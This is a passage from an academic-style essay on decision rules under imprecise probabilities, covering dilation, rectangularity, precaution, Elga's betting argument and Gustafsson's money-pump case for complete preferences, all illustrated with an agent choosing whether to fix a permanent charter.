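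Maximality and E-admissibility differ when an act is a compromise. Suppose the agent can't wait but could issue an advisory charter, worth 25 if the charter is good and −35 if it is bad. If *p* is 0.4, the advisory charter has an expected value of −11, better than Fix but worse than Leave. If *p* is 0.95, its expected value is 22, better than Leave but worse than Fix. Neither alternative is better on every probability function, so maximality permits the advisory charter. But on each function, at least one of them is better, so E-admissibility excludes it. An agent that compared its options only in pairs would fail to exclude it.

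With the Hurwicz rule, the agent values Fix and Wait just as an agent with the single credence *p* = 0.4 + 0.55α would, but this isn't always true of acts that pay off in opposite cases. If α is 0.75, the agent values a bet on a good charter as if its probability were about 0.81, and a bet on a bad one as if its probability were about 0.46. These add up to more than 1, which no single probability function allows.

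*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) also compares several of these rules using a numerical example. According to *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024), both Troffaes and Teddy Seidenfeld think maxmin compares unfavourably with E-admissibility.

### Is a rule that permits a gamble defective?

If the agent can't wait, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to impose a permanent charter to which one of the agent's own probability functions gives a 60 per cent chance of being bad. Whether this is a defect depends on what "permissible" means. If the rules are meant as complete accounts of rational choice, the agent makes no mistake by its own standards whether it fixes the charter or leaves things alone. If they only identify the acts that expected utility excludes, the agent must look for other reasons to choose among the rest.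 DiGiovanni takes the second view about altruists. The agent might, for example, reject Fix because the people who will live under the charter haven't agreed to it.

In either case, a permissive rule does not account for how much is at stake on each side. Suppose the range for *p* were 0.05 to 0.51. Fix would then be worth between −90 and 2, yet both rules would still permit choosing it over Leave. Maxmin has the opposite fault. If the range were 0.49 to 0.99, Fix would be worth between −2 and 98, and maxmin would still require Leave. The Hurwicz rule with α at one half gives the more sensible answer both times, but the agent then has to justify that choice of α. It seems best to use maximality and E-admissibility as filters to remove some bad options, because passing them is not much of a reason to choose an irreversible act.

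### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that permissive rules also fail in a simple series of choices. Take any claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. An agent receives two offers, one right after the other:

- *Bet A*: lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
- *Bet B*: win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

The agent knows about both offers from the start, learns nothing between them, and cares only about money, valuing each dollar equally. If it accepts both bets, it gains $5 whatever happens. If its credence in H is *x*, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*x* dollars and Bet B has an expected value of 25*x* − 10 dollars. Bet A is therefore worth accepting if *x* is below 0.6, and Bet B if *x* is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one of them.

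Suppose the agent's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the agent to refuse Bet A and then Bet B, even though accepting both would guarantee $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this. Similar bets exist for any imprecise credence. In the charter case, one bet could lose 6 if the charter is good and win 14 if it is bad, while the other wins 8 if the charter is good and loses 12 if it is bad. Together they guarantee 2, but an agent whose credence that the charter is good ranges from 0.4 to 0.95 may refuse both.

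Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if its credence were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. Its price for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be exactly $45, and Elga sees no point in objecting to exact credences while accepting exact prices. Refusing Bet A could instead narrow the agent's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it would go on to accept Bet B. But by the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather.

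The agent could also plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga objects that accepting or refusing Bet B has the same consequences for this agent as for someone who was never offered Bet A. If that person may refuse Bet B, and the agent doesn't mind breaking plans, it is hard to see why the agent must accept it.

### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. On his view, the agent may use one function in its set for the first choice and another for the second. This is consistent, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who finds it obvious that the agent has thrown away $5.

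Another reply is that an agent using maxmin would accept both bets if it thought ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation:

| | Lowest value if it accepts Bet B | Lowest value if it refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted Bet A | 5 | −5 |
| It refused Bet A | −7.5 | 0 |

Under maxmin, the agent can predict that it will accept Bet B if it accepts Bet A, and refuse Bet B if it refuses Bet A. It accepts Bet A because its first choice is between a certain 5 and a certain 0. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maxmin escapes his criticism, but objects that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Maximality and E-admissibility don't allow the same escape, because they permit the agent to accept or refuse Bet B even after accepting Bet A, so it can't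 predict what it will do.

Mahtani doubts that the maxmin agent can predict its choices either, because people who seem to have imprecise credences are typically inconsistent about bets. Someone asked to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London on a distant date may accept or refuse on a whim, and could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. If this inconsistency is a mark of imprecise credences, a defence of them can't assume that the agent reliably follows a rule like maxmin. Her point is strong against maxmin as a description of people but weaker against it as advice, because someone who adopts the rule and keeps to it can predict what they will do.

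Bradley and Steele argue more generally in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) and argues that choices over time are evidence for imprecise credences once we appreciate how complicated our intuitions about them are.

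Much of the remaining disagreement is about plans. An agent that reliably accepts Bet B after refusing Bet A never refuses both. Elga thinks that planning to accept Bet B gives the agent no reason to do so unless it dislikes breaking plans, but defenders of resolute choice think the plan can be a reason even without that dislike.

Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't settle whether the agent should fix the charter permanently, because he says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. One agent could adopt 0.8 and wait, and another could adopt 0.92 and fix the charter, without either violating his requirement. A post on the EA Forum nevertheless links to his paper, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, and treats it as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness, which relies on imprecise credences.

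### Greaves and Mogensen on cluelessness

The range for the charter covers only whether it will be good or bad. Most acts also have remote effects that are much harder to judge. Stewart mentions Andreas Mogensen's example of a child rescued from the Danube who might grow up to commit mass atrocities. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves argued that we can reasonably treat such possibilities as cancelling out, because the child might instead grow up to prevent an atrocity and we have no reason to think either outcome more likely. She called our position in such cases simple cluelessness.

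Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect an act to have better effects than its alternative and other reasons to expect worse effects, but don't know how to weigh them. For example, distributing bednets to prevent malaria may increase population growth, which could strain natural resources but could also speed up innovation and economic growth. These effects have no obvious symmetry, so we can't assume they cancel out. Greaves considered imprecise credences as a way to represent this situation.

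Mogensen developed the idea by combining imprecise credences with maximality. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Suppose a donation to the first does 90 units more good in the short run, while the difference in long-run effects could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. The total difference runs from −910 to 1,090. Under maximality, a donor who cares equally about everyone, present and future, may give to either charity. Unlike DiGiovanni's, this argument doesn't require unawareness, since the donor has already thought of population growth and knows roughly why it matters.

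Many readers take this conclusion as a sign that the argument contains a mistake. Mogensen himself suspects that one of the premises is false, and is inclined to blame maximality because it lets functions that put a lot of weight on bad remote effects have too much influence over what is permissible. Others blame the imprecise credences, and argue that nobody should have to adopt them if there is no good way to act on them. People who respond this way risk choosing beliefs for their convenient consequences. If the donor really can't weigh the effects of population growth, wanting clearer advice about charities doesn't give her a reason to think she can.

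Cluelessness would also lead maximality to permit more acts in the charter decision. Wait is worth at least 30 on every function, assuming that studying the charter has no other effects. If studying it had remote effects worth anywhere from −50 to 50, whatever the value of *p*, Wait could be worth as little as −20. Wait would then no longer be better than Leave on every function, and maximality would permit all three acts.

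### Precaution with imprecise probabilities

One response to unclear probabilities is the precautionary principle of avoiding the act that is more likely to end in catastrophe. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of this principle conflict with other requirements of rational choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had assumed people can compare all the outcomes, when the principle is mainly meant for cases in which they can't. Stewart proves two results that don't need this assumption.

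Stewart allows some events to be incomparable in likelihood, as they are when an agent's probability functions disagree. The proofs also don't require the agent to rank its options. They assume only that, whatever acts are available, at least one is acceptable. The first result has two premises:

- *Precaution*: if one of two acts is more likely to lead to a catastrophe, that act is unacceptable. If both are equally likely to, both are acceptable.
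- *Covariance*: suppose an act is more likely to lead to one outcome than to another that is better. If a second act differs only in swapping the states that lead to those two outcomes, only the second act is acceptable in a choice between the two.

Precaution and Covariance are inconsistent. Suppose one charter has a 10 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny and a 5 per cent chance of leading to a century of tyranny. Another charter reverses the two chances and is otherwise the same. Both have a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under Precaution. But permanent tyranny is worse, so only the second charter is acceptable under Covariance.

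A supporter of precaution can escape this fairly easily by giving up the claim that equal chances of catastrophe make both acts acceptable. Stewart anticipates this, and the second result uses a more cautious principle:

- *Weak precaution*: suppose each of two acts has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable.
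- *Trade-offs*: there is at least one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes and only one catastrophe among them, in which the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. None of the outcomes is negligibly unlikely on either act.

Suppose two charters could each lead to tyranny, to ordinary life or to a golden age. The chances of these outcomes are 1, 98 and 1 per cent under the safer charter, and 3, 1 and 96 per cent under the riskier one. If a 1 per cent chance is not negligible and 2 extra percentage points are a sufficient increase, weak precaution excludes the riskier charter. But if the utilities of the outcomes are −1,000, 0 and 100, expected utility is 66 for the riskier charter and −9 for the safer one. Anyone who considers the riskier charter even permissible must give up weak precaution.

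The proof is very short because the trade-offs premise amounts to the claim that weak precaution has an exception. A supporter of precaution can therefore deny the premise, but must then hold that the riskier act is never acceptable, however good the better outcomes are and however much more likely it makes them. Saying that the catastrophe is incomparable with other outcomes isn't enough, because under a rule like maximality incomparable acts are both acceptable, which is all the premise requires. The supporter also needs an argument that the agent must choose the safer of two incomparable acts.

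Weak precaution also doesn't apply in many of the cases that motivate it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 60 per cent for Fix, and between 10 and 30 per cent for Leave, because somebody else might impose a bad charter. If Fix is riskier on some probability functions and Leave is riskier on others, neither act counts as more likely to end in catastrophe, so the principle doesn't apply.

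Stewart doesn't reject precaution altogether, and discusses a two-step rule associated with Levi that uses precaution without letting it override every possible benefit. The agent first excludes every act that isn't E-admissible, then applies maxmin to the rest. In the charter example, the agent would choose Wait, or Leave if it couldn't wait.

The order of the steps can still lead to a reckless choice. Suppose the agent can't wait, but could adopt a rival permanent charter, worth −40 if the original charter is good and 60 if it is bad. The rival is worth 60 − 100*p*, which ranges from −35 to 20. For every value of *p* in the agent's range, either Fix or the rival is worth at least 6.7, so Leave is never the best act and the agent excludes it. Maxmin then selects Fix, whose lowest value is −20, over the rival, whose lowest value is −35. Without the rival, the agent would have chosen Leave,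 so adding a second gamble leads it to make an irreversible choice. Using maximality for the first step would keep Leave, but the step would make no difference, because maxmin never selects an act that is worse than another on every function.

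## Why can a range of probabilities make an agent depart from its own plan?

An agent with imprecise credences usually updates by conditionalizing every probability function in its set on what it has learned. This often narrows the agent's range of probabilities for a claim, but it can also widen it. In some cases, known as dilation, the range widens whatever the agent learns. An agent that expects dilation may know in advance that it will abandon a plan it now considers best.

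### Dilation

Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, give a short example with two coins. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads with some probability *p*, about which the agent knows nothing, so its set contains one function for each value of *p* from 0 to 1. On every function, the probability that the two coins land the same way up is

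1/2 × *p* + 1/2 × (1 − *p*) = 1/2

The agent therefore has a precise credence of 1/2 in a match. Then the first coin lands heads. The coins now match only if the second also lands heads, so the probability of a match is *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the first coin had landed tails, the probability would have been 1 − *p*, with the same range.

The agent had a precise credence that the coins would match only because the first coin was equally likely to land either way, which made the bias of the second irrelevant. Once the first coin has landed, whether they match depends entirely on the second, so its bias now matters, even though seeing one fair coin land hardly seems relevant to whether the other will match it.

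Hibshman and Weninger hope to avoid dilation by giving the agent credences about the functions in its set, then credences about those credences, and so on. They conjecture, with some support from simulations, that at high enough levels nearly all of these credences amount to spreading probability evenly over the original set. The agent's credence in a match would then stay at 1/2. However, this method assigns weights to the functions, and the agent said it had no basis for doing that.

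In the charter example, suppose that the agent has good grounds for a credence of exactly 0.8 that the charter is good, and that it can't get conclusive evidence. An adviser is about to give a verdict. The adviser may be an honest expert who is right nine times in ten, an enemy who is wrong nine times in ten, or anything in between. If *r* is the probability that the verdict is right, the agent's credence after a favourable verdict should be

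0.8*r* / (0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*))

This is about 0.31 if *r* is 0.1 and 0.97 if *r* is 0.9. An unfavourable verdict produces the same range, but the value is about 0.97 if *r* is 0.1 and 0.31 if *r* is 0.9.

Before the verdict, Fix is worth 60 on every function. Afterwards, it is worth between −38 and 95, so an agent that follows maxmin, which judges each option by its worst case, will choose Leave. Yet the plan to fix the charter whatever the adviser says is also worth 60 on every function, while the plan to leave things alone whatever the adviser says is worth 0. The agent can work all this out before the adviser speaks.

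Dilation doesn't always change the choice. If the agent knew that *r* was between 0.2 and 0.8, its range would still widen, but the probability of a good charter would be at least one half under every function.

### Predicting Y from X

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, analyse a simpler case. An agent has to predict whether a variable Y is 0 or 1, and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Before predicting, it will observe another variable, X, which is also 0 or 1, but it has no idea how X is related to Y. Its set therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y on which Y = 1 has probability 2/3. The agent follows the minimax rule, which makes the highest expected loss as low as possible. (This is maxmin stated in terms of losses.)

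Before the observation, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This plan has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution. No plan can guarantee a lower expected loss, because X may be independent of Y, and then observing X doesn't help predict Y.

Now suppose the agent observes X = 0. Then Y is certainly 0 if X always equals Y, and certainly 1 if X always differs from Y. Both relations are compatible with a probability of 2/3 for Y = 1, and so is every relation in between, so the agent's range for Y = 1 is now 0 to 1. Either prediction could therefore have an expected loss of 1. Choosing the prediction by a fair coin toss has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the probability of Y = 1, so minimax selects the coin toss. The same argument applies if X = 1, so the agent will end up with an expected loss of 1/2, although it had a plan with an expected loss of 1/3.

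The wider range also discards information the agent had. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and similarly for her other forecasts. The agent gives the range 0 to 1 after every observation, but the probability that Y = 1 on those occasions is exactly 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern extend calibration to sets of probabilities, and show that conditionalizing every function in the set fails their test in a case like this one.

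The agent would do better here to ignore X, but that isn't a general solution. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She doesn't know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats, so the probability that her door hides the car dilates from 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern add a small cost for switching. The best minimax plan is still to always switch. If she ignores what the host did, she will keep her door to avoid the cost, and if she conditionalizes and then applies minimax, she will switch with probability slightly below 1/2.

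### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by imagining the agent playing against a bookie who gains whatever the agent loses. The bookie picks a distribution from the agent's set, and the agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie picks it.

If the bookie has to pick a distribution before anyone sees X, the agent should predict that Y is 1 whatever X turns out to be. The bookie can choose a distribution in which Y is always 0 when X is 0, but then Y must usually be 1 when X is 1, because the overall probability of Y = 1 has to be 2/3. If the bookie can pick after seeing X, this restriction no longer protects the agent. When X is 0, the bookie can choose the distribution in which X and Y are always equal, and when X is 1, he can choose the one in which they always differ, so Y is 0 in both cases. Against this bookie, the agent should toss the coin,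 and should plan to do so from the start.

On this account, each strategy is consistent, and the agent seems inconsistent only because it plans for one game and then plays the other. The account also explains how information can hurt the agent. In the late game, the bookie sees X too and may be able to make more use of it than the agent can.

As Grünwald and Halpern say, most agents don't face a bookie, and prepare for the worst only because they don't know which distribution is correct. The early game therefore seems to be the better model in most cases. An adviser, for instance, is presumably honest or dishonest before giving a verdict. The late game would be a better model if, for example, officials heard the verdict before deciding whether to sabotage the charter.

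### Rectangularity

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition on the agent's set, called rectangularity, that removes the conflict. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the things the agent might observe. Take any functions P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ from the set, with repetitions allowed, and combine them:

Q(A) = P₀(E₁) · P₁(A | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ) · Pₙ(A | Eₙ)

Q's probabilities for the observations come from one function in the set, and its probabilities conditional on each observation may come from a different function for each observation. The set is rectangular if it contains every such Q.

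When the set is rectangular, the lowest expected utility of a plan *f* is

min over P₀ of Σ P₀(Eᵢ) · (min over Pᵢ of Uᵢ(*f* | Eᵢ))

where Uᵢ is expected utility according to Pᵢ. The agent can therefore find the worst case for each observation separately. Choosing the act with the best worst case after each observation then also gives the best worst case overall, so the agent has no reason to depart from its plan. In terms of the bookie, choosing late no longer gives him an advantage.

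An agent whose set isn't rectangular can make it rectangular by adding the missing combinations. In the prediction example, this means adding every distribution of X and Y. One of these combines "X equals Y" after X = 0 with "X differs from Y" after X = 1, which makes Y = 0 certain. The agent no longer believes that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, and it tosses a coin from the start. In the charter example, the credence of 0.8 becomes a range from 0.31 to 0.97 before the adviser speaks, so the agent plans from the start to choose Leave. In both examples the agent becomes consistent, but its new plan is worse than the one it gave up.

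Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, interpret the set as a panel of experts, each with their own probability function. Suppose the experts agree that the climate has a one-in-three chance of low sensitivity to carbon dioxide, but disagree completely about how to divide the remaining two-thirds between medium and high sensitivity. A government has to choose between two policies, whose utilities are:

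| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Policy B is worth about 6.7 according to every expert, while Policy A could be worth as little as 3.3, so maxmin selects B. Then the government learns whether sensitivity is high. If sensitivity is high, the policies are equally good. If it isn't, the probability of low sensitivity is somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Policy A is then worth at least 3.3, while Policy B may be worth nothing, so maxmin selects A. The government can therefore choose B knowing that it will no longer prefer B whatever it learns, and that it will prefer A if sensitivity isn't high.

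Bastianello and colleagues solve this by adding experts who combine the opinions of the existing ones. For example, one expert thinks high sensitivity is impossible and another thinks medium sensitivity is impossible. A new expert can take the first one's view of whether sensitivity is high, and the second one's view of how likely medium and low sensitivity are if it isn't. This new expert is certain that sensitivity is low, even though everyone on the original panel gave that a probability of 1/3. With the enlarged panel, the government chooses A from the start.

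But suppose the government can choose between a bet that pays 10 if sensitivity is low and a bet that pays 10 if it isn't. All the original experts value the first bet at 3.3 and the second at 6.7. With the enlarged panel, the lowest values are 1.1 and 0, so under maxmin the government chooses the first bet, which every original expert considered half as good as the second. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and attribute it to an increase in ambiguity. They also quote the opposing view of Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who think that consistency over time is compelling only where ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison.

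The opposing view seems right about this case, because the probability of low sensitivity was the one thing the panel knew. Whether the set needs enlarging also depends on what the government is about to learn. If it were going to learn whether sensitivity was low, instead of whether it was high, the original set would already be rectangular, and the probability of low sensitivity would stay at 1/3. But what the government will learn tomorrow seems irrelevant to how likely low sensitivity is today.

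### Paying to avoid information

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, assumes a single probability function, but a maxmin agent that foresees dilation may refuse free information. In the charter example, the agent expects 60 if it fixes the charter before the adviser speaks and 0 if it listens first, so it would give up anything less than 60 to avoid hearing the verdict. In the prediction example, the agent would give up as much as 1/6 to avoid seeing X. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined such cases in 2008.

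Maximality, which permits any act unless another is better on every probability function, has a milder version of the problem. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, illustrates it with a puzzle from Roger White. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true. You know nothing about A. Jack paints over both sides of the coin, then writes the true claim, "A" or "not A", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2. If you see the coin land with "A" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if A is true, so your credence in heads is now as imprecise as your credence in A. The same happens if "not A" faces up.

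Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $100 or losing $90. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of $5 on every probability function in your range, so you should take it. After seeing the painted side, you may take it or refuse it. Molinari finds that, under a version of maximality for choosing between sets of options, you may pay a small price to bet without looking, though you don't have to. Bradley and Steele's earlier paper, *Can free evidence be bad?*, is partly reassuring, since it proves that under another version it is always permissible to accept free evidence.

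Maximality also rules out the kind of reversal the government faced. If one act is better than another on every probability function after each possible observation, it must also have been better on every function beforehand, because each function obeys the ordinary rules of probability. An agent following maximality can have a preference that it will lose whatever it learns, but not one that will reverse whatever it learns. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, note Peter Walley's result that conditionalizing is the right way to update if the agent compares decision rules function by function. The conflict with conditionalizing arises when the agent ranks the rules by their worst cases.

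### Do these results discredit ambiguity aversion?

Economists call a preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion, and maxmin is a standard model of it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such models have absurd consequences over time, including agents refusing free information. They concluded that we should regard ambiguity-averse choices as mistakes rather than as rational.

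Marciano Siniscalchi replied that refusing information can reflect a trade-off between the value of the information and the value of commitment. This fits the charter example, where the agent would lose nothing by listening if it could bind itself to fix the charter whatever the adviser said. The agent therefore has reason to avoid its own response to the information, rather than the information itself. An agent with a single probability function may have a similar reason if it doubts that it will update correctly. The maxmin agent, however, expects to follow its own theory perfectly and still do worse according to every probability function it started with. Al-Najjar and Weinstein therefore have a strong case against applying maxmin afresh after each observation, but a weaker one against imprecise credences, which an agent can combine with other rules.

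White argues against the credences themselves. If you know you will rationally have a certain attitude tomorrow, with more evidence, it seems you should have it today. You know your range for heads will be as wide as your range for A, so you should have that range now, even though you know the coin is fair. *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari 2024) describes James Joyce and Seamus Bradley's reply that a range for one claim doesn't capture someone's whole attitude to it. Your credence in heads follows your credence in A if you see "A", and your credence in not-A if you see "not A". These are different states of mind with the same range for heads. Sarah Moss has proposed a weaker principle, which only requires your present range to lie within the range you expect to have. A credence of 1/2 in heads satisfies it.

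Molinari's own proposal is a principle about gambles called Strong Total Trust. A gamble is desirable to an agent if its expected value is positive on every probability function in the agent's set. Under this principle, an agent should find a gamble desirable on the supposition that its better-informed self would. Molinari proves that an agent that conditionalizes every function satisfies the principle, provided that it will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts and that none of its functions gives any possibility a probability of 0. In this sense, agents with imprecise credences value evidence, even when their decision rule permits them to avoid it.

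Suppose a sealed box contains the act the agent would definitely prefer if better informed, or the act already chosen if there is no such preference. For a choice between two acts, the principle is equivalent to the claim that the agent should prefer the box to keeping the chosen act whenever the box might contain the other one. Suppose the agent has chosen Fix and knows that the adviser is right between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. After an unfavourable verdict, every probability function puts the probability of a good charter below one half, so the box contains Leave. The box is worth between 65 and 75, compared with 60 for fixing the charter regardless. If the adviser could be anything from usually right to usually wrong, the agent would have no definite preference after either verdict, so the box always contains Fix.

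This is a good answer to the charge that imprecise agents have no respect for evidence. But it doesn't stop a maxmin agent from choosing Leave after the verdict, because Molinari's principles concern an agent's credences, not how it chooses when neither act is definitely better. Molinari also acknowledges that supporters of maxmin may not accept this definition of a desirable gamble.

### If the step after learning is irreversible

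The agent with the doubtful adviser has four main ways to deal with dilation:

| Policy | What the agent does | Value on every original function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | Listens, then chooses Fix | 60 |
| Apply maxmin again after the verdict | Listens, then chooses Leave | 0 |
| Make the set rectangular | Plans to choose Leave from the start | 0 |
| Avoid the verdict | Chooses Fix at once | 60, minus any price paid |

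If the agent keeps to the plan, it makes the charter permanent even though, on some of its probability functions, the charter has only a 31 per cent chance of being good. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the figure of 60 already accounts for every case in which an honest expert would have condemned the charter. But that figure covers only what the agent expected to hear. If the adviser also points out a flaw that the agent had never thought of, the original calculation no longer justifies an act that the agent can't undo.

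How much the agent loses by applying maxmin again depends on whether Leave is reversible. If the agent can still fix the charter next year, it loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime, and it can use that time to investigate the adviser. If it discovers that the adviser is an honest expert, following the verdict would be worth 70 by its original credences, which is better than fixing the charter whatever the verdict. But if the opportunity to fix the charter lapses, the agent loses the whole 60.

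Maxmin doesn't favour reversible acts as such. Suppose instead that keeping the present arrangements is the gamble, worth 100 if they are sound and −100 if they aren't, and that the agent's credence that they are sound is 0.8. A safe permanent charter is worth 0. If the same adviser gives a verdict on the present arrangements, the agent will impose the charter whatever the verdict is. With a rectangular set of probability functions, the agent will already prefer the charter before the adviser speaks. It then avoids any inconsistency, but commits itself to an irreversible act whose expected value is 60 lower than that of the present arrangements on every probability function it originally had.

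Avoiding the verdict creates a different danger, because the agent has to act before the information arrives. The prospect of learning is normally a reason to delay an irreversible act, but here it is a reason to hurry. The agent loses this incentive if the evidence will be conclusive, because its credence will then move to 0 or 1 instead of dilating. It also loses the incentive if it can commit in advance to ignoring a verdict it can't interpret.

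Molinari's box suggests that the agent could compromise by keeping to its plan unless another act is better according to every function in the updated set. With the doubtful adviser, the agent would fix the charter and secure the 60. With the reliable one, it would drop the charter after an unfavourable verdict. In the reversed example, it would keep the present arrangements instead of imposing the dull charter. For an irreversible act, the agent might make an exception and delay if waiting would lose little and it has a real chance of learning how far to trust the adviser.

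## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid sure losses?

An agent that can't rank some of its options may do worse than it had to, even if it learns nothing and never changes its mind. Suppose again that the agent's credence in a good charter ranges from 0.4 to 0.95 and that it can't wait. Fix is worth between −20 and 90, and Leave is worth 0. If the agent prefers one act to another only when the first is worth more under every probability function, it has no preference between Fix and Leave. It isn't indifferent either, since raising the value of Leave from 0 to 1 wouldn't make it prefer Leave. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

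Gaps in preferences can also come from values. Suppose the agent knows exactly what two permanent charters would do. One scores 100 for liberty and 40 for prosperity, and the other scores 40 for liberty and 100 for prosperity. The agent thinks liberty deserves between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, but can't be more exact. If liberty gets 30 per cent, the liberty charter is worth 58 and the prosperity charter is worth 82. If it gets 70 per cent, these values are reversed. Adding 1 to either charter's value doesn't make it better than the other on every weighting.

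This test for a gap assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive. If the agent were indifferent between the two charters but preferred an improved liberty charter to the original, transitivity would require it to prefer the improved one to the prosperity charter too. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incomplete preferences, and conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

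### The basic money pump

Suppose that making the charter permanent requires a year of preparation, which reduces utility by 5 and teaches the agent nothing.

| | If *p* is 0.4 | If *p* is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare, then fix | −25 | 85 |
| Prepare, then abandon | −5 | −5 |

Leaving the charter alone is better than preparing to fix it and then giving up, whatever *p* is. But the agent has no preference between either of these plans and the third, which is to prepare and then fix the charter. It may therefore begin to prepare, since it doesn't prefer to leave the charter alone, and later give up, since it doesn't prefer to go ahead. It then ends up with −5 when it could have had 0, even though it knew all the options from the start.

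A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In the usual version, the agent starts with A. She prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. She trades A for B, then B for A−, and the trader keeps the difference between A and A−.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this pump doesn't force the agent to lose. She could keep B after the first swap, and B is not worse than A by her own preferences. Gustafsson's argument that rational preferences must be complete therefore uses a longer series of offers.

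### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The argument has the following premises:

- *Insensitivity to souring*: a gap between two options persists if one of them becomes slightly worse. Gustafsson treats this as part of what a gap is. He also assumes that if a gap persists when one option gets slightly worse, it persists when the other does.
- *Unexploitability*: a rational agent that knows which choices it will face doesn't pay for what it could keep for free. In particular, swapping A for B and then B for A− is an irrational sequence.
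- *Rational decomposition*: if an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational.
- *Separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has passed up.
- *Future-choice independence*: whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent predicts.
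- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it can get to those choices without acting irrationally.
- *Possibility*: the agent could face the series of offers below.
- *Preferential invulnerability*: if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter how unlikely the offers are.

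Gustafsson first derives a principle of precaution. Suppose the agent prepares to fix the charter and then gives up. This sequence is irrational, so one of the two choices must be irrational. Separability implies that giving up wasn't the irrational choice, because the agent had no preference between its remaining options. So the mistake was to start preparing. Future-choice independence implies that starting was a mistake even if the agent would have gone on to fix the charter. In general, an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so may leave it with a slightly worse version of that option and can't get it anything it prefers.

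Now suppose that the agent will receive up to four offers, and that preparation is no longer necessary:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses 5 and leaves things as they are | Receives offer 2 |
| 2 | Loses 10 and leaves things as they are | Receives offer 3 |
| 3 | Fixes the charter for free | Receives offer 4 |
| 4 | Loses 5 and fixes the charter | Leaves things as they are for free |

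The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4, it has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. If it refuses offer 3, it might therefore pay 5 for a charter it could have fixed for free, and it wouldn't get anything it prefers to fixing the charter, so precaution requires it to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between losing 10 and fixing the charter, and again the agent might do either. If it refuses offer 1, it might therefore lose 10 instead of 5, and it wouldn't get anything it prefers to losing 5. So precaution requires it to accept offer 1 and pay 5 to leave things as they are, which it could have done for free by refusing every offer.

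Gustafsson argues that an agent can have complete preferences without already holding an opinion about every possible pair of options. It only needs to be disposed to rank any two options if it compares them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

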